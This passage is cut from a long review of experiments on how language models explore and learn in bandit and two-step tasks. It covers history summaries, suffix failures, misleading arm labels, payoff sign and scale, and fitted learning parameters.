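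The wording of the text version makes this habit especially easy. The CogBench prompt describes a rare trip by stating that the player "boarded the spaceship to planet Y, arrived at planet X", traded with an alien and received treasures. The next question offers planet X or planet Y. A language model that repeats the planet name closest to "treasures" answers X, which is also the planner's choice. If the rare trip ended in junk, copying would still give X, but the planner would choose Y. GPT-3 also tended to choose Y after such trips, which requires something more than copying, such as avoiding the planet named next to "junk". A rule that combines copying and avoidance still uses only one line of the text.

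Akam and colleagues also simulated a richer "latent-state" strategy, in which the player assumes that one of the two planets is currently the good one and updates its belief about which after every trip. It always boards the ship associated with the planet it believes is good, without predicting where the ship will land. Its choices look almost exactly like a planner's, including how the influence of earlier trips gradually fades.

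Akam and colleagues thought such strategies were unlikely to explain most published results in people, because participants usually make only about 200 trips and learn the structure of the task beforehand. This argument is weaker for language models, because a model could make the same choices by repeating words, whereas a person needs practice in the game to discover that the last reward predicts the better ship.

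It is similarly uncertain whether a model that predicts people's choices decides as they do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave language models information about the two-step task but did not train them on human choices. In some comparisons, these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, a language model trained on data from human experiments.

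### Copying that looks like caution

GPT-3's preference for the more familiar machine is similarly ambiguous. It could reflect uncertainty aversion, a dislike of options with unknown odds, or a tendency to copy frequent words, because the familiar machine's name also appears more often in a raw history. In the unequal condition, "Machine J" might appear in three lines of the record and "Machine F" in only one, so either tendency would lead the model to choose J.

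Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested directly whether models copy earlier choices. They wrote artificial histories for a bandit task with ten arms, in which the last choice was repeated up to 100 times, and checked whether models picked the most frequent arm or the one that had paid best. Gemma2 2B chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time. The larger Gemma2 27B did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose the arm that had paid best. Copying can therefore explain some models' choices, but it can't be assumed for all models. Because the repeated choice was also the most recent one, the Gemma2 2B result could reflect recency as well as frequency.

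Copying can also hide exploration. Suppose the model favors the repeated name so strongly that it gives the less familiar machine a probability of 10% with one choice left and 40% with six. That increase would be a lot of directed exploration, but at a temperature of 0 the model would answer J in both cases. The shift would change the model's answer only in games where the two machines were already nearly tied, whereas recording the probabilities of "F" and "J" would reveal it in every game.

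### Conditions that would separate the explanations

Some checks need only the existing data. Akam and colleagues recommend adding a predictor for whether the last choice was the correct one, which removes the false sign of planning that appears when a learner already favours the better ship. Researchers can also test how far back past trips influence choices. Under the reward-as-cue rule, only the last trip matters, whereas a planner's choices also depend on earlier ones.

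Distinguishing a planner from a latent-state player is harder. Akam and colleagues did it by fitting both strategies to the choices and comparing the fits, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trips for each strategy. Binz and Schulz had 4,000 trips in total, split into games of 20. A new condition would be more decisive than more data of the same kind. The first two rows below concern planning, the third caution, and the fourth directed exploration.

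| Added condition | If the model uses the strategy | If a rival explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Name the ships by colour and state where each usually goes | The planning pattern stays | A model that copies planet names loses the pattern |
| Swap the ships' usual destinations during the game | Choices adjust to the new destinations | A fixed habit keeps choosing by the old ones |
| Mention the less familiar machine in extra lines that give no payoffs | An uncertainty-averse model still avoids it | A model that copies frequent words chooses it more often |
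| Offer six more rounds, but replace both machines after each round | The model explores no more than with one round left | A model that reacts to the word "six" still explores more |

The first condition rules out copying, but a model could still follow a habit such as "treasure on X, so take the red ship". The second condition deals with such habits, and *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used occasional swaps of this kind for the same reason. Suppose the ship that used to go to X now usually goes to Y. After finding treasure on Y, a planner that has noticed the change boards that ship, while a player with the old habit boards the other one. The game must be long enough for the player to notice the swap, and 20 trips may be too few.

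The last condition addresses a weakness of the text version of the horizon task. At the first free choice, the CogBench prompts for games with one and six free choices differ only in the stated number of rounds left. A model might explore less than people because it overlooks that detail, or explore more because the word "six" changes its answer for some unrelated reason. Replacing the machines after every round keeps the word but removes any benefit from learning about them. If the model still explores more in the six-choice games, it is responding to the word, not the value of information.

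Language models are well suited to such comparisons because they keep no memory between prompts, so an experimenter can give a model two versions of a history that differ by one line. A person who played both versions might remember the first, so studies of people have to compare different games or different groups.

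## Do the results depend on how the history is presented?

When payoffs are fixed, a player can identify the best arm equally well from a raw history or a summary of it, so a player who follows the rewards should choose in much the same way from either. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared the two formats in 2024 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They found only one combination of model and prompt that explored well, and its prompt summarised the history.

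### The five-armed game

In their main game, one arm pays a point with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, a gap of 0.2. A game lasts 100 rounds. The 32 prompt designs include a hint to explore, a summarised history and written reasoning as options. The researchers compared the models with three simple rules:

- The greedy rule tries every arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest average so far. It never gives up expected reward in order to learn.
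- UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", adds a bonus to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus for an arm tried n times is √(1/n) in the version used here, so it favours arms that the player has barely tried.
- Thompson sampling works out which payoff rates are plausible for each arm given its record, and draws one of them at random. It picks the arm with the highest draw, so a little-known arm still gets chances while an arm with a long, bad record gets very few.

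In a game with two arms, A pays with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, and the player tries each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A fails and B pays. A's average is then 0, and B's will always stay above 0 because it has paid once, so the greedy rule never returns to A. UCB adds an exploration bonus to each average, which gives A a score of 0 + 1 = 1 and B a score of 1 + 1 = 2, so it picks B. If B then fails twice, its score drops to 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91 and UCB returns to A. Thompson sampling has a one-in-six chance of picking A right after the first two tries.

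With five arms, the greedy rule is more likely to stop choosing the best arm, because any of the four worse arms can give a reward while the best one fails. That happens in 35% of games. In 48% of 1,000 simulated games, the greedy rule never chose the best arm in the second half. This share is higher than 35% because the best arm can also start well and then have a bad run.

### Why reward was not enough

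Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure, meaning that from some round onwards the player never picks the best arm. They usually counted it over the second half of the game. In the opposite problem, a uniform-like failure, the player keeps choosing all the arms almost equally often without narrowing down to the better ones. They measured this by how often the player chose its least-used arm.

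They used these measures because reward was too noisy. Always choosing the best arm earns on average 20 points more per game than always choosing a worse one, while luck alone moves the total by about 5 points in either direction. Thousands of games would average out the luck, but GPT-4 was slow and expensive, and most of its prompts got ten runs. With the basic prompt (buttons, no hint, raw history, no reasoning), GPT-4's median reward was higher than UCB's, although it had a suffix failure in five of its ten runs. In the lucky runs it settled on the best arm almost at once and lost very little reward, whereas UCB was still losing reward to exploration at round 100.

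A player who has abandoned the best arm loses another 0.2 points on average in every round, so the loss is easier to see in a longer game. The researchers ran the basic prompt 20 times for 500 rounds each. GPT-4 abandoned the best arm in more than 60% of these runs and earned much less than UCB or Thompson sampling. A suffix failure is therefore a reasonable early sign of poor long-run performance, but it doesn't identify the cause. A player can drop the best arm because it misread the record, or because it read the record correctly and saw no reason to look further.

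### The one success

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on all 48 combinations of prompt and temperature, with 20 runs each, and Llama 2 on 32 combinations, with ten runs each. Both did worse than GPT-4, which the researchers tested on only ten of 72 possible combinations in the main game. The table shows six of those ten, all at temperature 0, with the greedy rule and Thompson sampling for comparison.

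| Prompt or rule | Suffix failures | Rounds spent on the arm with the best average so far |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 5 of 10 | 52% |
| Summary added | 6 of 10 | 99% |
| Hint added | 7 of 10 | 59% |
| Written reasoning added | 5 of 10 | 78% |
| All three added | 3 of 10 | 93% |
| All three, with a second reminder to reason | 0 of 10 | 69% |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |

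None of the three additions helped on its own. Raising the temperature to 1 with the basic prompt hardly helped either, with four failures in ten. Wang and colleagues later concluded from their two-armed games that sampling noise mainly changes how choices look and leaves the underlying rigidity in place. Asking GPT-4 for probabilities removed the suffix failures but caused uniform-like ones. It still chose its least-used arm in eight to ten of the 100 rounds, compared with about four for UCB.

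The famous success is the prompt in the sixth row, which had no failures in ten runs. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, so the researchers repeated the prompt in 40 games of 200 rounds and found one suffix failure. They also ran the same prompt with a raw history, which failed in five of 40 games. They describe the difference as fundamental, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time even if the format had no effect. The raw history even had the higher median reward. On these figures alone, the importance of the summary is plausible but far from established.

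A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence, though only for GPT-3.5. The researchers generated 30-round histories with different rules and asked the model for a single choice. It picked the arm with the best average in 34% to 50% of cases with the raw format, depending on the rule used, and in 82% to 94% with a summary. GPT-3.5 therefore fails the invariance test, because the summary added no information about the payoffs.

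The same experiment shows why researchers cannot diagnose poor exploration from single choices. UCB picked the least-tried arm in 46% of cases when the histories came from random play, but in only 9% when they came from UCB itself. A low figure can mean either that a player neglects unfamiliar arms or that earlier play had already explored them.

### Did the prompt reveal a capability or supply one?

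Krishnamurthy and colleagues recognized that their result can be read in two ways. On the positive reading, GPT-4 could already explore but needed the right prompt to do so, and the summary only rearranged information it already had. *Exploration with Foundation Models* supports this reading, since it found that explicit instructions helped.

Some newer models also explore widely when asked. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed models in interactive environments and asked them only to gather as much useful information as they could in up to 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 90% of the predefined checkpoints, and GPT-4.1 reached about half. But models that explore widely when that is their only task may still explore too little when asked to earn points.

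The negative reading is that the experimenter's program did part of the task. The history of a five-armed bandit can be summarized in ten numbers, but many decisions have no such summary. When a shop recommends products, the best product depends on the customer, so one average per product discards the differences between customers. Deciding which past customers resemble the new one is a large part of the problem.

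Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, show that GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on how the experimenters summarized the history. They gave it a record of 1,000 rounds with five arms, where the best arm depended on five numbers shown in each round. When their program averaged similar rounds into groups, GPT-4o chose the best arm barely more often than the 20% expected from guessing. When the program kept only the past rounds most similar to the new one, GPT-4o was right about half the time, and a mixture of the two methods reached about 60%. A simple linear regression beat all three.

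Someone who plans to run GPT-4 together with a program that keeps the tallies can reasonably say that the combined system explored well in this game. The result is weak evidence about GPT-4's own strategy, because the prompt recommended exploring and supplied the averages. The exploration cannot have come from the summary, though, because with the summary alone GPT-4 was an almost perfect greedy player and abandoned the best arm about as often as the greedy rule does.

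### Arithmetic, reading and exploration

A model given a raw history can miscalculate the averages or overlook some of the lines it should count. It can also calculate the averages correctly and still choose the arm that looks best when trying another would be worth more. Any of these errors can produce a suffix failure, but only the last is a failure to explore.

Harris and Slivkins separated them by removing the need to explore. They gave models a finished raw record in which every arm had the same number of tries, and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, and tended to do worse as the record got longer and the top two averages got closer. The correct answer depended only on the averages in the record, so a longer record gave the model more to read and count but added no uncertainty. Harris and Slivkins, who both worked on the 2024 study, consider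 this a partial explanation of GPT-4's failures there. GPT-5-mini made no errors at any length or gap they tested.

A model with a code interpreter doesn't have to do the calculation itself, but it must still read the record and pass it to the program correctly. In a small task where the best arm depended on two numbers, GPT-4 improved enough with an interpreter to overtake GPT-5.2 without one, so calculation was evidently a large part of GPT-4's difficulty there. In a version with described situations and a more complicated payoff rule, GPT-4o did worse with the interpreter than with any other aid, so an interpreter is little help when the model can't identify the right calculation.

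The reverse control does the reading and arithmetic for the model, for example by summarizing the history, and leaves it only the exploration. GPT-4's 99% greedy play with a summary and no reasoning is the clearest sign of an exploration failure in the 2024 data. Schmied and colleagues went further by having Gemma2 27B write out the UCB rule, calculate every arm's score and then act on the scores. They checked the calculation and the choice separately and found a problem that better arithmetic would not fix, which they call a knowing-doing gap. The model calculates the right scores but then picks an arm other than the highest-scoring one.

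### BanditBench

The largest comparison of formats uses BanditBench, a set of bandit tasks that Nie, Su and colleagues built in *EVOLvE* (2024) to extend the earlier 2024 study. Its 16 ordinary bandits combine few or many arms, meaningless or descriptive names, two types of payoff and two levels of difficulty. Each model played each bandit 30 times. Besides raw and summarised histories, the researchers tested a third format that gives UCB's two terms for every arm, the average and the bonus, so the model only has to add them and pick the largest total.

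They compared each combination of model and method with the others and scored it by its win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which it earned significantly more reward.

| History format | Gemma-2B | Gemma-9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 |
| Summarised | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| UCB terms supplied | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 |

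UCB itself reached 90.6. The summary helped both Gemini models but halved Gemma-9B's win rate, so it does not simply let a model show what it can do. The last row is harder to explain by poor arithmetic, because Gemini 1.5 Pro only had to do one addition per arm and still did no better than with a plain summary, staying about 30 points below UCB.

Nie and colleagues also tracked how often Flash used its least-tried arm, on a scale where 100% means that all arms get equal use. With a summary, Flash scored 10.2% after 100 rounds and 1.1% after 1,000. The score fell almost tenfold as the number of rounds grew tenfold, so the most neglected arm got practically no further tries after round 100. Over the same period, the share of Flash's choices that went to the best arm rose only from 9.3% to 10.7%, while UCB's rose from 33% to 65%. Evidently, a summary that shows a neglected arm's low count in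 every round does not make a model try that arm.

After the researchers trained Flash on games played by UCB, it reached a win rate of 65.6 with a raw history, more than the larger Pro achieved in any format. So a model like Flash can use a raw history, although the trained model may partly have learned when UCB typically switches arms instead of reading the history more carefully. But in *When Greedy Wins* (2025), training on bandit games increased language models' suffix failures, and the trained models tended to choose the best arm either almost always or hardly ever.

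### What later models changed

The format of the history also mattered for GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that Park and colleagues ran the same five-armed game with both models, using a history that gave more weight to results from arms the model had been unlikely to choose. Both models succeeded with this history. Without the reweighting, GPT-4o had suffix failures and GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly.

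GPT-5-mini read a simple record perfectly, so a study can no longer assume that a model fails at a five-armed bandit because it cannot find the best average. The tendency to commit early has lasted longer than the difficulty with reading records. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this tendency in searches where every query returns an exact value, so there are no averages to calculate. In one search, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. With 48 queries, GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting reached 72% of the maximum on average. A few lines of code that spread most of the queries across the whole range and then searched near the best point found reached 97%.

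The researchers then replaced the growing record with periodic summaries, though only for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Its result on the hidden curve rose from 33% to 62% of the maximum. The summaries contained no new measurements, but they included notes on unexplored gaps and a question about whether the search was stuck, so the effect of a tidier record can't be separated from that of advice to explore. Another experiment avoided this problem by splitting the 48 queries into four separate searches, each starting with an empty record, and keeping the best result. Qwen2.5-7B's score doubled to 66%. An ideal player would gain nothing from the split, because a single long search could have made the same queries. The model's score was therefore limited by its own record or by its tendency to stick with what it had already found.

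Models can still struggle to use long records in harder tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks, sorts 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview by hand. In 38 of them the model settled on a poor approach without testing alternatives, and in 27 it failed to find or use evidence it had collected earlier. At least 18 runs must have had both problems, so even a newer model's failure to explore can be hard to separate from a failure to use its record. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models proposed candidates closer to those already in their history than all but one of the comparison methods did.

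These later studies do not show how a frontier model from 2026 would play the original five-armed game. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which reuses the suffix-failure measure, tested two much smaller models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B. A useful next test would give GPT-5-mini the game with a raw history and with a summary, in at least a hundred runs each. Since it makes no errors when asked to find the best average in such records, suffix failures in both formats would point to a lack of exploration. If it failed only with the raw history, the format would be changing how it uses averages it can work out.

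## Do models respond to the rewards or to the words?

The arms need names no matter how the experimenter presents the history. A language model may use these names to predict which arm will give a reward. Austin and colleagues measured this effect by keeping the rewards fixed and changing only the names.

### One game with four kinds of name

Their game lasts ten rounds and has three arms, with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25 points. In the main condition an arm pays the same amount every time, so one try is enough to learn its value. The researchers used four kinds of label:

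- random strings such as "f4tjo5", which serve as a neutral control;
- rank labels ("Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward");
- adjectives with a positive, neutral or negative tone, such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful";
- names that call on general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert".

In the helpful version, the arm with a reward of 75 has the most promising name. In the misleading version, the best and worst arms swap names. The task is presented as an explicit bandit problem, a farmer choosing between fields, or a website recommending clothes. Each model played ten games per condition with a summarised history.

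The table gives regret as a share of the largest possible loss, 500 points (ten rounds at 50 points each). A player who tries every arm once and then stays with the best one loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 points, a regret of 0.15, which is also UCB's score. An average below 0.15 means the player skipped at least one arm in some games. In each pair of figures, the first is for the helpful version and the second is for the misleading version.

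| Model | Story | Random strings | Rank labels | Adjectives | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Bandit | 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.09 / 0.29 | – |
| | Farm | 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.28 |
| | Clothing | 0.16 | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.04 / 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Bandit | 0.29 | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.51 | – |
| | Farm | 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.01 / 0.97 |
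| | Clothing | 0.47 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Bandit | 0.15 | 0.13 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.15 | – |
| | Farm | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| | Clothing | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.22 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.56 |

With random strings, Qwen3-32B did about as well as UCB in all three stories. With helpful rank labels in the bandit story, it chose "Highest Reward" in every round of all ten games. When the researchers swapped the labels, its regret rose to 0.79. OLMo's regret of 1.00 in the clothing story means it chose the worst arm in every round of every game.

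For Gemini, most kinds of label made little or no difference. The exception was the clothing story with real garments, where the prompt also describes the user's climate. In one game with a cold climate, a flannel shirt had given a reward of 25 and a midweight T-shirt 50, and Gemini had not yet tried the tank top, which would have given 75. In its written reasoning, Gemini called the tank top "objectively the worst choice" for the cold, and a round later it went back to the flannel shirt. But the warmer shirt had already given a lower reward than the lighter one, which was a reason to try the tank top.

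The experiment may have made Gemini look more robust than it is. Gemini could reason at any length before choosing, while the other two models had only 150 tokens, and the game was very easy. In a five-arm version, Gemini's regret with misleading rank labels in the bandit story was 0.60 instead of 0.27, and it tried fewer than three of the five arms on average.

### Learning without meaningful names

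Rewards can still guide a model when the names carry no meaning. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) turned text classification into a bandit task. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B read a request of the kind people make to a digital assistant, picked one of 150 categories, and was told whether it was right. Only its correct guesses stayed in the prompt. Its accuracy rose from 9% to 84% when the categories had real names, such as "calendar update", and from 1% to 28% when they had meaningless codes. With codes and no feedback, accuracy didn't improve, so the gain to 28% came from the rewards.

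The gap between 84% and 28% is partly due to a harder search, because the model has to find the right code among 150 by guessing. When the researchers gave it one correct example of each category, it reached 59% with codes.

With real names, accuracy also improved somewhat without correct feedback. In another version, each prompt contained a random tenth of the past guesses, both right and wrong. Accuracy rose from 25% to 58% with correct feedback, and still reached 45% when the researchers reversed every verdict. Monea and colleagues call the gains without correct rewards negligible, which is true of their simpler method but not of this one.

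### Is it a mistake to trust a label?

In a classification task, using the name "calendar update" is part of finding the right answer. Using the names is also defensible in the semantic bandit, because names usually mean something and the standard prompt does not warn the model that they might be arbitrary. Austin and colleagues treat any influence of the names as a departure from reward-driven choice, but this standard is fair only if the player has reason to doubt that the names are informative.

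Suppose an arm labeled "Highest Reward" pays 25 and the player has tried nothing else. A player who trusts the label completely concludes that the other arms pay less than 25 and keeps choosing that arm. It pays 25 every time, so the player never sees evidence against the label. The player's reasoning is correct, but because the label is false, the player ends with the worst possible score.

A player who has some doubt about the label should act differently. Let q be the player's confidence that the label is right. Suppose another arm would give 25 points less per round if the label is right and 25 points more if it is wrong. In the first case, the player loses 25 points by trying that arm. In the second, the player can stay with it for the remaining nine rounds and gain 225 points.

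Expected gain from trying = (1 − q) × 225 − q × 25

This is positive whenever q is below 0.9, so under these assumptions staying makes sense only if the player is more than 90% sure of the label.

Austin and colleagues also tested prompts with a warning that action names "may be misleading and are not guaranteed to correlate with reward". A player could hardly read this and remain 90% sure. In the bandit story, the warning cut Qwen's regret from 395 points to 235 with misleading rank labels and raised it from 0 to 32.5 with helpful ones. The difference between misleading and helpful labels shrank by about half, from 395 points to 202.5. A player who disregarded the names would lose about 75 points in either case.

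Qwen relied less on the names once it had reason to doubt them, so the defence accounts for part of the effect. The remaining difference is much harder to justify. Gemini's behaviour in the clothing story fits the defence better, since the warning alone reduced its regret from 277.5 points to 90. Ten games per condition are too few to determine the size of these changes, but the direction is fairly consistent, as the warning lowered regret in 13 of the 16 misleading conditions across Qwen and OLMo.

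When the researchers added the sentence "Make sure to explore", Qwen's regret in the misleading bandit game fell further, to 122.5 points. So Qwen can largely ignore the names, although in this condition the researchers, rather than Qwen, decided that it should explore.

### How people combine hints with experience

People also have to weigh what they are told against what they observe. Su, Ho and Gureckis (2025), in *Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task*, gave people a written hint before each game with five arms and 20 choices. They also described how an ideal learner would use the hint:

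belief in a set of payoffs ∝ prior belief × fit with observed rewards × exp(γf)

Here f measures how well the payoffs agree with the hint, and γ sets how much weight the hint gets. For a definite hint such as "Arm 3 is the best", f is 0 if the payoffs agree with it and minus infinity if they don't. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the learner rules out every set of payoffs that contradicts the hint, and no later reward can change that. If a player reads "Highest Reward" as a definite hint, the formula gives the same result as complete trust. A vaguer hint, such as "Arm 1 is around 40", makes values far from 40 less plausible without ruling them out, so later rewards can outweigh it.

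People trusted the hints less than this ideal learner did. When a hint correctly named the best arm, they usually chose it first but then spent five to seven rounds trying others. Centaur, the language model trained on human choices, did the same, but Qwen never tried another arm in the helpful bandit game. The comparison is indirect, however. Each person played 15 games and met some false hints, which gave them good reason to check later ones. Qwen started every game afresh and had only ten rounds.

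People given a misleading hint did worse at first than people given no hint, then improved. Su and colleagues conclude that these people learned the hint was false. But in their main example, the arms give 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70 points on average, and the false hint ranks the 20-point arm above the 60-point arm. A player can find the 70-point arm without discovering the error, so the result does not show that people would overcome a false label on the worst arm. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed instructions even when this led to worse outcomes. The obvious next experiment is to have people play the semantic bandit itself.

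People also respond to features they know are irrelevant. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026), 504 people chose between coloured options that appeared at random on the left or right. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules, which included ignoring position. Yet when both colours differed from those in the previous trial, people were about four percentage points more likely to choose the same side again after a reward than after no reward. These people would also fail a strict invariance test, although their choices depended mostly on colour. The size of a failure therefore matters. A four-point shift is compatible with a strategy based on rewards, but the ten games that OLMo spent entirely on the worst arm are not.

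### The sign and size of the rewards

Austin and colleagues also ran the game with 100 subtracted from each payoff, making the payoffs −25, −50 and −75. This preserves the order of the arms and the gaps between them. It doesn't change UCB's choices either, because the same arm still ranks first when every average drops by 100.

The language models explored much more. In the bandit story, Qwen's regret with misleading rank labels fell from 0.79 to 0.17. With helpful labels it rose from 0.00 to 0.15, because Qwen tried the other arms even though the label was right. Distrust of the label could explain some of this, since a player may doubt that the highest reward on offer is a loss.

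This explanation cannot account for the results with random strings, which contain no claim to doubt. In the farm story with such strings, OLMo tried an average of 1.4 arms when the payoffs were positive and 2.8 when they were negative, and its regret fell from 0.47 to 0.14. A player following a very simple rule would produce this pattern. It assumes that every untried arm pays zero and always picks the arm with the highest estimate. It stays with an arm that pays 25, but after a payoff of −25 it switches, because every untried arm looks better. This player never chooses an arm to learn about it. Yet a researcher who tested OLMo only with losses might conclude that it explores well, and one who used only gains might conclude that it hardly explores.

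To find out where the change occurs, the researchers fixed the model's first choice as the arm with the most promising name and varied that arm's payoff from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They recorded whether the model switched in the next round. Qwen and OLMo switched much more often after payoffs below zero. Gemini showed a clear effect only in the clothing story with real garments. The size of the payoff had no consistent effect in this test.

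In the full games, however, the unit seemed to matter. When the researchers divided all payoffs by 100, Qwen's average regret with misleading rank labels fell from 0.81 to 0.51, with a drop in all nine combinations of cover story and noise level. Dividing by 100 is like counting in dollars instead of cents, so it adds no information about which arm is best. The rule that starts from zero would make the same choices in both units.

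### The cover story

The games with random strings are also the best test of the story's effects, because the names do not favour any arm. With positive payoffs, OLMo tried 2.5 of the three arms on average in the bandit story, 1.4 in the farm story and 1.2 in the clothing story. Its average regret in the farm and clothing stories was 0.47, close to the 0.50 of a player who picks one arm at random and never switches.

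OLMo may have recognised the textbook problem in the bandit story. The farm prompt gives the same rules, including that each field has a fixed but unknown average, so missing information is not the cause. The clothing story changes the theme but also adds facts about the user and the climate.

Stories can change people's choices as well. Ben-Artzi and colleagues describe work by Feher da Silva and Hare, who found that people showed far fewer signs of model-free learning when given a clear story, such as one about magic carpets that fly to mountains. The explanation was that people understood the rules better. But a story does not remove every irrelevant influence. In Ben-Artzi and colleagues' own experiment, people tended to return to a rewarded side about as strongly with a story about a magical forest as with abstract instructions.

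Weaker evidence suggests that the question itself matters. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini predict rewards for an algorithm that recommends news articles. The algorithm's regret was 32 without the model's help, 26 when they asked the model how likely the user was to click on each article, and 35 when they asked what reward an unchosen option would have produced. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences may be due to chance.

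### What a balanced design can repair

Randomly assigning names to arms prevents the simplest mistake, counting a preference for a word as learning. In the two-armed game of *TextBandit*, machine 2 is always better. The small model Qwen3-4B stood out from the other language models in this game but resembled them in games with three or five arms. It may have learned from the feedback or been biased toward the number 2. Only games in which machine 1 is better could separate these explanations.

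Balancing helpful and misleading labels keeps them from biasing the average, but it can hide how the model chooses. In the farm story, OLMo's regret was 0.03 with helpful rank labels and 0.91 with misleading ones, which averages to 0.47. Its regret with random strings was also 0.47. The rank labels determined nearly every choice, whereas with random strings OLMo mostly stayed with whichever arm it had happened to pick. Researchers therefore need to report results for helpful and misleading labels separately.

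Random strings remove most of the meaning from the names, so they are useful for testing whether a model can follow rewards at all. They don't change the sign of the payoffs, the unit or the story. They also make the test less like the decisions that agents face in practice. A supplier name like "Premium Logistics" suggests quality, so Qwen's score with random strings would be a poor guide to how it would treat that supplier.

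Using several cover stories shows how much a result depends on the setting, but not which story leads the model to use its real strategy. An average over stories may not describe its behaviour in any of them. Agreement between stories is more informative. With random strings and positive payoffs, Qwen's regret was 0.15 or 0.16 in all three stories, and it stayed between 0.16 and 0.21 when the researchers made the payoffs very noisy. This is good evidence that Qwen was comparing payoffs, but with only three arms and large gaps between their payoffs, the greedy rule would earn nearly the same score.

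## Do fitted learning parameters describe how a model decides?

Players who compare payoffs differ in how much weight they give each new payoff and how strictly they follow the comparison. Psychologists estimate both by fitting a choice model, a formula that uses past choices and rewards to calculate the probability of the next choice. A program searches for the parameter values that make the player's actual choices most probable. The search returns values for any player, even one who doesn't decide by comparing payoffs, yet researchers often treat these values as traits, such as slow learning or rigid choice.

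### The update and the choice rule

The most common choice model has two parts. The Rescorla–Wagner update keeps an estimate Q of what each arm pays. After each round, it moves the chosen arm's estimate towards the reward r:

new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward and the estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the player corrects. The softmax rule then turns the estimates into probabilities. For two arms, X and Y:

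P(Y) = exp(βQ_Y) / (exp(βQ_X) + exp(βQ_Y)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_Y − Q_X)))

Here β is the inverse temperature. The player picks at random when β is zero, and picks the arm with the higher estimate more often as β grows.

The table applies both formulas to the three trips in the trader prompt, counting crystals as 1 and an empty hold as 0. Both estimates start at 0, α is 0.2 and β is 3.

| Trip | Result | Update | Q_X | Q_Y | Chance of Y on the next trip |
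|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, empty | 0 + 0.2 × (0 − 0) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | Y, crystals | 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) | 0 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 3 | Y, empty | 0.20 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.20) | 0 | 0.16 | 62% |

With a learning rate of 0.8, Q_Y would rise to 0.80 after trip 2 and fall back to 0.16 after trip 3. The fourth choice therefore can't distinguish a slow learner from a fast one, but the third can, because the fast learner would choose Y 92% of the time. A single choice provides little information about the parameters, so fitting them requires many choices.

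Researchers who study people interpret the learning rate as the weight a person gives recent outcomes relative to older ones. At a rate of 0.2, an outcome keeps about 11% of its weight after ten more visits to the same arm, while at 0.8 it keeps only 20% after one. A high rate helps when payoffs change, and a low rate helps when they are fixed but noisy. Researchers interpret a low inverse temperature as random exploration, inattention or error. The effects of the two parameters also overlap. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) shows that the learning rate affects both how fast a player learns and how noisy the player's choices remain after learning.

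At a sampling temperature of 0, a language model's choices contain no randomness for β to describe, so a low β means only that the formula predicts them badly.

### Learning which machine wins its pair

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, investigated whether language models judge a payoff by its size or by how it compares with the alternative. They fitted learning parameters and also ran a test that does not depend on the fitting. They published the final version in 2025 as *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*.

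They adapted five bandit tasks from human studies for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral, all at a sampling temperature of 0. In a learning phase of 48 to 60 rounds, the models saw slot machines in the same pairs or trios each time and were told the payoffs of all the machines on offer. The models then chose between every possible pair in a transfer test, without feedback. Each combination of model, task and prompt was run 30 times, for a total of 1,200 runs.

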